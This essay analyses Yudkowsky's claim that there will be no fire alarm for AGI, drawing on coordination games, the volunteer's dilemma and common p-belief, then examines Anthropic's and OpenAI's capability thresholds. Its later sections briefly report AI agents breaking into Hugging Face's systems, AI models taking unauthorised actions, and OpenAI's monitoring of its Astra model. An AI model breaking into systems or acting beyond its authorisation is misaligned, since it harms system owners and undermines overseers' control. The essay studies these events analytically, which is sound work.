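The formula also implies that a public signal carrying no information (α = 0) gets no weight, however much people want to match each other. On that basis, residents should hardly have responded to Proulx's announced drills, but they did. Ann and Ben's game allows for this response because it has two stable outcomes, and any public event can tip people from one to the other if they expect it to. Economists call such an event a sunspot. A drill can turn a siren into a sunspot by teaching people what everyone will do when it sounds.

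Public signals can also do harm. In the model, the average squared error of people's responses is 0.25 with only their private signals. Adding the weaker public signal should reduce this to 0.20, but people rely on it too heavily and the error rises to 0.36. In a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2005) argued that the model actually favours transparency. That dispute is about whether public information makes people better off, and doesn't affect the formula for the weights.

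### When one person is enough

Only one person has to phone the fire brigade. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed situations like this, where one volunteer provides something that benefits everybody. Each person would rather act than see nobody act, but would prefer somebody else to do it.

Let *b* be each person's benefit if somebody acts, and *c* the smaller cost to anyone who does. There are *n* people, who can't consult each other, and each acts with probability *p*. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who holds back gets *b* unless all the others hold back as well, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. In a stable outcome where everyone behaves alike, the two options must be equally good, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one:

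b − c = b × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹)

This simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so each person holds back with probability (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all *n* of them hold back is that number multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, c/b is 0.25. With two people, the chance that nobody acts is 0.25², or about 6%. With three, it is 0.25^1.5, or 12.5%.

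| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that everyone knows that help is needed, knows that the others know, and so on. Pinker makes this point in an excerpt from his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows…*, published in Behavioral Scientist. His example is a landlord who needs a tenant to change the furnace filter. If the landlord puts up a notice, every tenant can hope that another will do it. But suppose you overhear the landlord telling your neighbour about it and slip away unseen. Your neighbour doesn't know that you know, so he can't rely on you, and you can leave the job to him.

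Pinker and three colleagues turned this into an experiment, reported in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) and described by Jarrett (2016) in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility*. More than 2,000 people recruited online, in groups of two or five, played market stallholders who earned $1 a day. Sometimes the market manager needed one of them to fetch supplies, which cost the volunteer half a day's earnings. If nobody volunteered, the manager fined everyone the full dollar. As in the hot-dog game, participants learned of the need from a loudspeaker or from a messenger who also told them how much the others knew.

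People mostly volunteered when only they knew about the need, and held back when they knew that the others also knew but the others were unaware of this. With one more layer of knowledge they volunteered again, and with another they held back. When the loudspeaker announced the need, an intermediate share volunteered, and that share was lower in groups of five than in groups of two. With private messages, group size made little or no difference.

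Common knowledge thus reproduced the bystander effect in this game, although it had helped people work together in the hot-dog game. It encourages people to act if acting becomes more worthwhile when others do it too, and discourages them if acting becomes less worthwhile. A siren that everybody can hear should therefore make people more willing to walk out together and less willing to phone the fire brigade.

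Pinker overstates the case when he says in the book excerpt that the classic bystander effect is simply what happens when rational people play the volunteer's dilemma well. *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) describes an experiment in which a "victim" steadily lost money until one of the bystanders paid a fixed cost to stop the loss. Everyone could see how much the victim needed help, so nobody could misread the situation. Most lone bystanders helped at once. With two bystanders, most people waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer, as the theory predicts if each hopes that somebody else will pay.

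But the theory also predicts that victims do worse in larger groups, when in fact they got help sooner and more often. About 30% of the participants never helped. If willingness to help varies like this, there is a 30% chance that a lone bystander is someone who never helps, but the chance that all four bystanders in a group are such people is under 1%. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that people gave less often when others could also give, but that the recipient ended up better off. The volunteer's dilemma is therefore better at explaining why each person waits than at predicting whether anybody acts.

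### Which game AI risk resembles

People can respond to AI risk in several ways, and common knowledge would affect those responses differently, but Yudkowsky treats responding as a single act, like leaving a building.

Speaking up about a danger resembles Ann and Ben's game because it is safer when others do it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Michael Chwe's model of this, in which people join a revolt only if enough others do. In a version of one of his examples, four researchers sit round a square table. Each would publicly criticise their employer if at least three of the four did so, but each has confided only in the two people beside them. Every researcher therefore knows that three people are willing, which is enough, yet nobody speaks. None of them can tell what the person opposite thinks, and each knows that if that person is unwilling, both neighbours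 will count only two willing people and keep quiet.

If three of the four had talked to each other as a group, all three would speak. People would know fewer opinions in total than in many larger networks, but the three would have common knowledge of one another's opinions. A small meeting can therefore do for its attendees what Yudkowsky expects only an alarm to do.

The first person to speak still faces a volunteer's dilemma. She takes most of the social risk, and speaking then becomes easier for everyone who agrees with her. Even if the whole office knows that everybody has doubts, each person may wait for someone else to begin.

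Research is closer to the volunteer's dilemma, because a solution that one team publishes is available to everyone. But AI safety consists of many problems, so a second team can usually add something. The more people already work on it, though, the less a newcomer is likely to add, as Yudkowsky argued about people who wait for general agreement. Morris and Shin show that people who gain by acting differently from the rest give the public signal less weight than it deserves as evidence. If the motive to differ is as strong as the motive to match was in the worked example (*r* = −0.8), the weight falls from 20% to 12%. A researcher choosing a neglected problem therefore has good reason to rely on her own judgement.

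This complicates Yudkowsky's imagined-agreement test. A researcher who mainly wants to be useful might feel less need to move into alignment research if everyone agreed that she should, since many others would be moving too. But the jobs, funding and respected colleagues that a career depends on are also easier to find in a popular field. The test can't show how strong each effect is.

A joint halt, in which all the leading developers stop building more capable systems, looks most like a coordination problem. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) discusses the classic example of two army divisions that would win if they attacked together but would each be routed if they attacked alone. A developer might likewise be willing to stop only if it was sure its rivals would stop at the same time.

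A halt is a coordination problem only if each developer would rather stop with its rivals than continue while they stop. Otherwise the developers are like the two farmers in an example from David Hume, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. The farmers' corn ripens at different times, and both would do better if each helped with the other's harvest. But the farmer whose corn ripens first would have no reason to return the favour once his own harvest was in. His neighbour can see this, so she doesn't help him, and both lose corn. The farmers fail because they already understand each other's incentives, so they would need a binding contract rather than an alarm.

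Evidence can determine which of these situations the developers are in. Suppose, with invented figures, that a joint halt is worth 3 to a developer, and that continuing alone is worth 4 if it goes well and −20 if it ends in disaster. If the developer thinks the chance of disaster is *d*, it prefers to continue alone when

4(1 − d) − 20d > 3

which is true only if *d* is below 1/24, or about 4%. A developer who puts the risk at 1% would break a halt, while one who puts it at 10% would keep to it as long as the others did. Common knowledge can't bring about a halt among developers who all think the risk is 1%. They first need evidence strong enough to change their estimates, and only then does it matter whether each can be sure of the others.

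### Knowing the signal but not the response

Grace objects that common knowledge of an alarm doesn't tell people what to do about it. Everyone may know that everyone has heard the siren, but they still have to judge how serious it is, and some responses make a person look more frightened than others. An alarm that makes it acceptable to go and take a look doesn't help someone who thinks it is time to jump out of the window. Her example is the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, which could have made the whole world take a danger seriously at once. Even then, it was not obvious what would count as evacuating. Surrender was one candidate, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

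People can agree in advance on how to respond to an alarm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis argued that a public event creates common knowledge of a conclusion if everybody knows that everybody will draw that conclusion from it. People who have been through the same drills will all take a siren to mean "leave by the stairs", and will know that the others do too. Grace partly anticipates this when she says that an authority can skip the argument about what is reasonable and tell people what to do.

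This reply works for buildings, but it implies that a siren works mostly because people have already agreed on how to respond to it. A dramatic AI event would therefore not be an alarm merely because everyone had seen it. One person might conclude that companies should publish more test results, another that governments should ban further training, and they would still be judging each other's choices. The event would work much better as an alarm if developers or governments had publicly committed to a specific response beforehand.

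### Degrees of common belief

Grace also finds the idea too all-or-nothing. She argues that the things that make caution less embarrassing come in degrees and help even in small amounts. For example, five people can have common knowledge of some compelling evidence, or Bob can seem slightly more likely to realise that you have seen real signs of danger. She adds that if alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, nobody who hears one can be certain that it has worked this time, so strict common knowledge should rarely arise.

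Her point about certainty is stronger than it may look, because even a very long chain of knowledge can be useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a problem from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Lizzi and Joanna want to eat where their favourite chef is cooking, at either restaurant A or restaurant B. If they both meet him at B, each gains 2. Going to A is always safe, but anyone who goes to B alone loses 4. Only Lizzi knows where he is. If he is at B, her computer e-mails Joanna, Joanna's computer confirms, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on, but each message has a small chance of getting lost.

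Rubinstein proved that both should go to A, however many messages get through. If Joanna receives nothing, the chef is probably at A, so she goes there. If Lizzi sends a message and hears nothing back, either the message or Joanna's reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because Joanna could reply only if it arrived. So Lizzi thinks it more likely than not that Joanna received nothing and will go to A. To risk B, Lizzi would need to be at least two-thirds sure that Joanna was going there, so she goes to A as well. The same reasoning applies to Joanna if she has received one message but not the next, and so on for any number of messages.

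Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, offered a better way to measure how close people are to common knowledge, by replacing certainty with a probability, *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely, everyone thinks it is at least *p* likely that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. *Beyond unison*, a paper about people making music together, explains that when *p* is close to 1, people can coordinate almost as well as they could with common knowledge. Lizzi and Joanna fail because, however many layers of certainty they have, each thinks it more likely than not that the other is a step behind.

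Ann and Ben don't need certainty either. Ann needs to be more than 80% sure that Ben will leave, so it is enough if they have common 0.9-belief that both have noticed the smoke. In general, if leaving alone costs *L* and leaving together gains *G*, the required level is

L / (L + G)

With a loss of 4 and a gain of 1, this threshold is 80%. If the embarrassment were only a quarter as bad, it would be 50%. A small improvement can therefore help in two ways, by making people surer of each other or making it less embarrassing to be wrong about them. This answers the objection that common knowledge is all or nothing, and does so by accepting most of what Grace says.

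People also seem to treat publicity as a matter of degree. In one study by De Freitas and colleagues, 60 participants read about events such as a car crash outside a shared garden. When two neighbours had watched the crash together, participants were 88% confident that one of them knew about it. They were 76% confident that he thought the other knew that he knew, and still 73% confident with four more layers of such beliefs. If Ann and Ben were about that sure of each other, they would fall just short of the 80% they need. Participants also tended to credit people with more knowledge of each other's thoughts than the stories justified, so some groups may coordinate on a signal that was not actually public.

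Graded belief still allows sudden changes. Ann and Ben stay seated at 75% but may both get up at 85%, so a minor event can make them leave after a long period when nothing seemed to happen. In a large group with different thresholds, the cautious will leave first and the rest will follow gradually, as Grace expects. The paralysis Yudkowsky describes is more likely where everyone has a similar, high threshold, perhaps because they all work in a profession that punishes the same kind of mistake. Either way, even a disputable sign can partly serve as an alarm, so smoke and alarms differ less sharply than his essay implies.

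### Where evidence and permission overlap

In a model, it is easy to separate a signal's value as evidence from its effect on what people expect of each other. In the worked example from Morris and Shin, the public signal had a weight of 0.56, of which 0.20 came from the information it carried and 0.36 from people's wish to match each other. The two effects are much harder to separate outside a model, because what other people believe is often evidence too.

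A puzzle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how closely common knowledge and evidence can be connected. Two people at a barbecue both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both already know that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces this fact and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone with a messy face has wiped it. Nobody moves at the first ring, and at the second they both reach for a napkin.

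Each has reasoned that if their own face were clean, the other person would have seen no sauce, concluded from the announcement that their own face was the messy one, and wiped it at the first ring. The announcement told them nothing new about the sauce, but it made the other person's inaction evidence. Similarly, if everybody knows that everybody has read the same alarming report about a danger, a knowledgeable colleague's calm could be better evidence of what she thinks than if she might not have seen the report.

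Learning about someone's beliefs is informative when they know something that you don't. Suppose that you and a colleague both start at odds of 1 to 1 that a system is dangerous. Your own tests have a likelihood ratio of 2, and hers, which are independent of yours, have moved her to 3 to 1. Once she tells you, you should be at 6 to 1:

1 to 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 to 1

If she has only read your results, her opinion adds no evidence and your odds should stay at 2 to 1. Her remark makes it just as socially acceptable for you to worry, whether or not she has evidence of her own.

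Grace suggests that hearing of Stephen Hawking's concern about AI is more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person has taken responsibility for judging the danger. His opinion was evidence only to the extent that he knew or had worked out something his listeners had not. However strong that evidence was, his opinion could reassure a nervous physicist about her reputation, and she might not notice whether the evidence or the reassurance had changed her mind.

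Asking a listener for the probability of disaster before and after she hears a speaker's opinion could show whether it gave her evidence or permission to speak openly. If her number rose, she treated his opinion as evidence. If it stayed the same but she began to speak openly about the danger, he gave her permission. But this test relies on her reporting her own estimate accurately. If Yudkowsky is right that people mistake embarrassment for doubt, permission alone could raise the number she reports.

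## Why the essay expects no alarm for AGI, and the replies

Yudkowsky's first five premises are about people and buildings. The sixth applies the argument to AI by claiming that every sign of AGI's approach will be arguable. He means that shortly before AGI arrives, well-informed people will look at the same events and reasonably disagree about whether it is close. This is a stronger claim than that somebody will always object.

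### Inventors who misjudged their own inventions

Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a fission chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Four years after the Wrights' flight, some respected intellectuals who were further from the work still called heavier-than-air flight impossible.

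Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether a technology is two years away or fifty, so we learn little from hearing an expert say it. He doesn't claim that a forecast of fifty years really means two, since people also said that flight was decades away when it was. Suppose 90% of experts say "decades" when a technology is decades away, and 80% still say it two years beforehand. The remark then has a likelihood ratio of 90/80, or about 1.1, in favour of a long wait, so it should barely change anyone's estimate.

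Two anecdotes can't establish percentages like these. Yudkowsky chose Wright and Fermi because they were wrong, and a fair test would also count inventors who correctly predicted success. Fermi's estimate is also less damning than it looks, because he gave a chain reaction a 10% chance. Given what an atomic bomb could do, that was reason enough to start work in 1939.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect the same trouble with AI. The people who know most determine when a technology arrives, but most forecasters have average knowledge and judge by how hard the problem looks to them. Tools also improve. He asked on Twitter how long it took before one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks, and the most common answer was five years. So researchers who think AGI is remote because current systems take months of painful tuning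 are judging by tools that will soon be obsolete.

Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had thought it through. At one conference, most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that it was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%, and within months one paper reported up to 70%. No program had reached 80% when he wrote the essay, but the gap was much smaller.

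Grace's survey of 352 researchers gave him broader evidence. Some, chosen at random, were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they put the 50% point 121 years away. The others were asked a similar question about every *task* and put it 44 years away. The first group had already answered questions about particular occupations, including one they expected to be automated especially late, so they may have given a later date for all occupations to stay consistent. Even so, an estimate that changes by 77 years with the framing of the question is a poor way to detect AGI.

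Even a perfect forecaster might give no warning. Suppose AGI needs one more insight, and each year there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody has it. The average remaining wait is twenty years, and it stays at twenty years until the insight comes. If AGI needs three such insights in turn, the average wait starts at sixty years and falls to forty and then twenty, so people who could count the missing insights would see AGI approaching. Yudkowsky thinks they can't count them, because nobody can tell which insights are missing until almost all of them have been found.

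### What one success proves

In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Some people had thought this would require progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky thinks we learned a little about progress in AI and a lot about chess, which turned out to be winnable with methods that were useless for anything else.

A program can win for either of two reasons. AI may have made broad progress, or the game may have a cheap solution that nobody expected. If broad progress guarantees a win, and a program otherwise wins only if the game is easy, then

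likelihood ratio for broad progress = 1 / chance that the game was easy

The table applies this to three people who all start with a 10% belief in broad progress but disagree about the game.

| Chance that the game was easy, judged beforehand | Likelihood ratio of the win | Belief in broad progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 12% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 27% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |

People who disagreed about how hard Go was will therefore disagree about AlphaGo, and all of them may be reasonable. Yudkowsky adds that early successes are a biased sample, because AI will first manage the impressive-looking tasks whose difficulty people have most overestimated. So the sceptic in the top row will often be right. AlphaGo impressed Yudkowsky more than Deep Blue did because DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go, but he conceded that anyone could argue the opposite.

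*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars as feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now achieved all of them, but none was widely taken as such a sign.

But the evidence accumulates over several successes. For the sceptic in the top row, ten independent successes have a combined likelihood ratio of about 9.3 (1.25¹⁰), which raises the chance of broad progress from 10% to 51%. The sceptic can reply that all ten tasks were easy for the same reason. That gets harder to believe as the tasks become more varied, and a single trick that makes them all easy starts to look like broad progress itself. So the successes can be convincing together even if each one is open to dispute. They may show that AI has advanced a long way, but not whether AGI is two years off or twenty.

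### Criteria that come too late

Leading researchers had published articles explaining what would convince them that AGI was near. Yudkowsky summed up their criteria as seeing how to build AGI with current tools, finding that their own work no longer felt difficult, and being very impressed by how smart an AI seemed in conversation. He thought they would experience these things only when AGI almost existed. The second may never happen, since companies pay frontier engineers to do things that are still hard.

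Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss the third sign. ChatGPT impressed many people in conversation in 2022, and four years later they are still arguing about when AGI will arrive. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that some people thought its release had some of the characteristics of an alarm, because it made the public more aware of AI. So this sign came well before Yudkowsky expected it. It still failed as an alarm, because naming a criterion had not committed anyone to act on it.

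Yudkowsky's law of continued failure is the rule that an institution failing badly now will also mishandle the next warning. It implies that such an institution would respond badly to even a clear sign of AGI, but it doesn't make the signs themselves any more open to dispute. The law has exceptions, since some governments have gone on to deal with dangers they had ignored.

### Concern without an alarm

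Grace is agnostic about whether AGI will have an alarm, but she doubts that people need one. When something like smoke drifts into an ordinary room, she writes, one person asks whether the others can smell anything, another wonders if it is smoke, and a third gets up to look. They keep comparing how worried they are and gathering information until they agree on whether to worry. She thinks societies handle most dangers in much the same way, with a few brave people speaking early and putting up with the embarrassment.

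Grace's clearest case is the ozone layer. A few people were already worried about CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, and were investigating them. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported the theory that these gases were depleting ozone, and national bans followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, also began with a few people who were worried about particular experiments. It grew until scientists held the Asilomar conference, although some of their colleagues opposed them to the end. Climate change has had many supposed alarms, from Californian wildfires to Greta Thunberg's speeches. Grace knows of none that settled the matter, yet huge numbers of people take climate change seriously.

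Grace's examples are just cases she knew something about, and people tend to remember the dangers that somebody dealt with. The ozone case also fits Yudkowsky's account better than she allows. The academy's report was a public statement by an authority, and governments acted after it appeared. Gradual argument among scientists seems to have produced the report, which may then have made it acceptable for governments to act.

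Yudkowsky thinks that people who realise no alarm is coming should act now. Grace replies that the lack of an alarm is not evidence of danger, so it shouldn't prompt action from anyone whose best guess was that AGI needed no attention. She thinks such a person should keep reading the evidence and correct for everybody's reluctance to look frightened. She compares the situation to a society that believes the world is flat. Knowing that no event will ever make the world's roundness undeniable is not a good reason to start believing that it is round.

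### What a slow response costs

One reader of Grace's essay accepted that alarms are rare and thought this was the problem. The reader argued that a way of creating common knowledge about a danger is hard to set up, so most dangers don't have one, and people respond to them late or badly. The reader's examples were COVID-19, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters, and global warming. Grace had also used COVID-19 as an example, describing concern that rose and fell in waves and varied enormously from person to person.

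These cases don't show that an alarm would have prevented the bad outcomes. Challenger and Chernobyl were accidents within organisations, where much depends on who has the authority to stop an operation. Global warming continues even though concern about it is respectable in much of the world, so embarrassment can't be the main obstacle to stopping it.

Nothing in Grace's account guarantees a response in time, however. Imagine a profession in which 1% of members take a danger seriously and that share doubles every two years. The share passes half after about eleven years. If fear of looking foolish stretches the doubling time to three years, it takes about seventeen. The fear slows the response without stopping it, but if the danger arrives in year fifteen, the slower profession is too late. Banning CFCs was still worthwhile after some of the damage had happened, whereas Yudkowsky thinks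 a late response to AGI would be worth very little.

### Alarms for a smaller group

An alarm only has to create common knowledge among the people who need to act, and those people may be a small part of society.

*[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to sound an alarm of this kind. The author later apologised and withdrew the call, but stood by the post's probabilities of AGI and did not lower their estimate of the danger. They had decided that sounding an alarm was unlikely to produce the calculated, concerted effort that was needed.

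People sometimes talk about their personal fire alarm for AGI, meaning whatever would convince them that it was near. By Yudkowsky's definition, that is only strong evidence and not a fire alarm, because convincing one person doesn't create common knowledge.

A company is a more promising place for an alarm. If everyone at an AI developer knows that a certain test result means they must stop, that result can be an alarm for them even if the public never hears of it. Only a few companies build the most capable systems, so alarms inside them could matter a lot.

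### Alarms that people build

Grace points out that fire alarms, unlike smoke, don't occur naturally. Somebody built the detector and chose how much smoke would set it off. She suspects that people wouldn't run outside so fast if they had discovered a natural object equally sensitive to fire. She suggests, not very seriously, an alarm that blares from every building when GPT-7 appears and stops once the authorities have checked that the situation is safe.

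Her point exposes a gap between Yudkowsky's sixth premise and his conclusion. Most fire alarms are false, yet drills can teach people to leave when they hear one. So even if every sign of AGI is arguable, one could still set off an alarm, provided people had agreed in advance on the trigger and the response. Yudkowsky answered that they wouldn't agree. He expected that if anyone proposed such an alarm, the next person would propose a completely different one.

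AI companies have since built something similar for their own models. They define a dangerous level of capability, test new models against it, and commit to precautions if a model reaches it. These thresholds concern particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, rather than the arrival of AGI. They are still a fair test of whether agreeing on a trigger and a response in advance can make people act on evidence that is open to dispute.

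### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. According to Anthropic (2026), the company also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. That would have made the threshold an alarm for the whole industry.

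The policy's third level of protection, ASL-3, required Anthropic to stop a model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required the company to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from sophisticated thieves other than states. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic first applied this standard, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

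Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed such protection. But the policy also covered models that might be near a threshold, and the company wanted to refine the measures before they became necessary. It added classifiers that screened users' requests and the model's answers, and more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights.

Anthropic acted on arguable evidence because it had already written a rule for such cases. The rule called for releasing the model with stronger safeguards, which is much easier than stopping.

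The threshold had far less effect outside the company. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its approach had created little of the consensus about risk it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported was also ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Because Anthropic was itself uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to act. This is some of the best evidence for the sixth premise, because Anthropic had designed the thresholds and wanted them to persuade people.

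Anthropic published this assessment with a new version of the policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections by itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi appreciated the honesty but thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. People can't rely on a policy as a fire alarm if the company that has to obey it is free to change it.

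### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out a more drastic response for its highest level of risk, "Critical", which was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

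OpenAI reached this point in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It described what it did next in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), *Path to Astra* (2026) and *Safety overview* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
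|---|---|
| 7 August | Said Astra might be Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra, because work that met the new requirements continued. Whether this broke the company's own rule depends on what triggers the rule. If a possible Critical rating was enough, OpenAI should have halted development on 7 August until it had specified the safeguards. If the rule required a confirmed rating, OpenAI had its safeguards ready by the time it confirmed one. The framework calls for extra safeguards on any model forecast to become Critical, but it uses the word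 "halt" for reaching the threshold itself.

OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still rewriting it eleven days after first suspecting that Astra had become Critical. OpenAI, which was supposed to halt, was therefore also writing the standard for starting again and judging whether it had met that standard.

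The threshold was only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI began the two-week pause after agents running on its other models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it also began to monitor all use of the model with tools. It estimated that its monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

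The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly admit the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone is in the same position as Ann if she walks out without Ben. But one developer's decision to ignore a danger can then weaken another developer's response to its own alarm.

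In December 2026, three months after the release, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said the models' behaviour supported OpenAI's Critical rating, according to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The institute had misjudged how long its test would last, much as Wright had misjudged flight. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

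This result was also open to dispute. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and that no security team was defending the network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Engadget reports that the centre nevertheless told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and to treat any from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Like a fire warden, the centre had used its authority to give an instruction based on disputed evidence, but the instruction was about hacking, not AGI.

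### The forecast in late 2026

Yudkowsky's prediction covers the ten, five and two years before AGI, so nobody can fully judge it until AGI arrives. His claim that people would keep disagreeing has held up so far. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, and now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, Patel published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil, looking at the same evidence, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, a slightly different milestone.

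People may go on arguing about AGI even after it has arrived, although Yudkowsky thought that a working AGI, at least, would settle the matter. OpenAI, a leading developer, said in September that Astra meaningfully approximates AGI, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and Axios ran the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Researchers nevertheless still debate whether AGI is years or decades away.

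Yudkowsky also wrote that people would probably stay in the same state of uncertainty until very near the end, and this part of his forecast looks weaker. In 2017 the researchers in Grace's survey put the 50% point 44 or 121 years away. Erdil, the more cautious voice in 2026, put it 14 years away. The range of respectable opinion has clearly moved, although Erdil's figure is one person's estimate rather than a survey result. Either Yudkowsky was wrong to expect so little change, or the end is very near. He allowed for the second possibility, since he thought the signs might become so blatant just before AGI that people would find it acceptable to say it was ten years off.

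Worry about AI has also become far more respectable than Yudkowsky expected. He predicted that the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against such worries when AGI was almost complete. OpenAI now publishes warnings about unauthorised actions by its own models, and Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. ChatGPT and years of argument by people who risked looking foolish both contributed to this change, but no single unmistakable sign caused it. This is closer to Grace's account than to Yudkowsky's. By 2023 some readers of his essay had concluded that there had been a fire alarm, while others warned that the concern might fade as concern about COVID-19 had. In 2025 Yudkowsky still thought people were reluctant to sound alarmist.

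An alarm in his sense also has to establish that action is due, and his forecast that no alarm would come has held up better on this point. Anthropic complained in February 2026 that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. A researcher can now say in public that AGI may be close, but she can't assume that her colleagues, her employer or her government agree on what to do about it.

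## Whether an agent incident can be evidence without being an alarm

AI companies now sell agents, which can run programs, send messages and change files as well as answer questions. Some agents have done harmful or unauthorised things, and people who worry about AI often count these incidents as evidence of danger. When the public takes little notice, the same people can say they expected this, because an incident is only smoke and not an alarm. This position is coherent, but it makes it easy to treat both the incident and the public's indifference as support for the same view.

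### Two scales

A signal's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio. We can separately measure the social permission it gives by asking how much more willing people would be to act in front of others if the signal didn't change their estimate of the danger.

A signal can be strong evidence without giving anyone permission to act, or the reverse. An engineer who is the only person to see a test result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 has very strong evidence, but she has no more permission to act than before, because nobody else knows about it. The residents in Proulx's announced drills had permission to leave but almost no evidence of a fire.

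| Signal | Strength as evidence | Permission it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke under a door | Very strong, for a fire | Little, while everyone else looks calm |
| Routine fire alarm | Strong, for a fire, but weaker than smoke | A lot after drills or when staff enforce it, little beside someone who ignores it |
| Announced drill | Almost none | Enough to get residents outside |
| Small agent incident | Weak, for claims about how agents behave | Enough to ask for tighter access controls, not to call for a halt |
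| Public catastrophe caused by an agent | Strong, for the claim that agents can do grave harm | Enough for almost anyone to admit to being afraid |

The last two rows are judgements, since nobody has measured them. They also show that a signal has no single value on either scale, because evidence is always for a particular hypothesis and permission for a particular act in front of a particular audience. After a catastrophe, a minister could admit without embarrassment that she was frightened, but she might still look foolish if she proposed closing every data centre.

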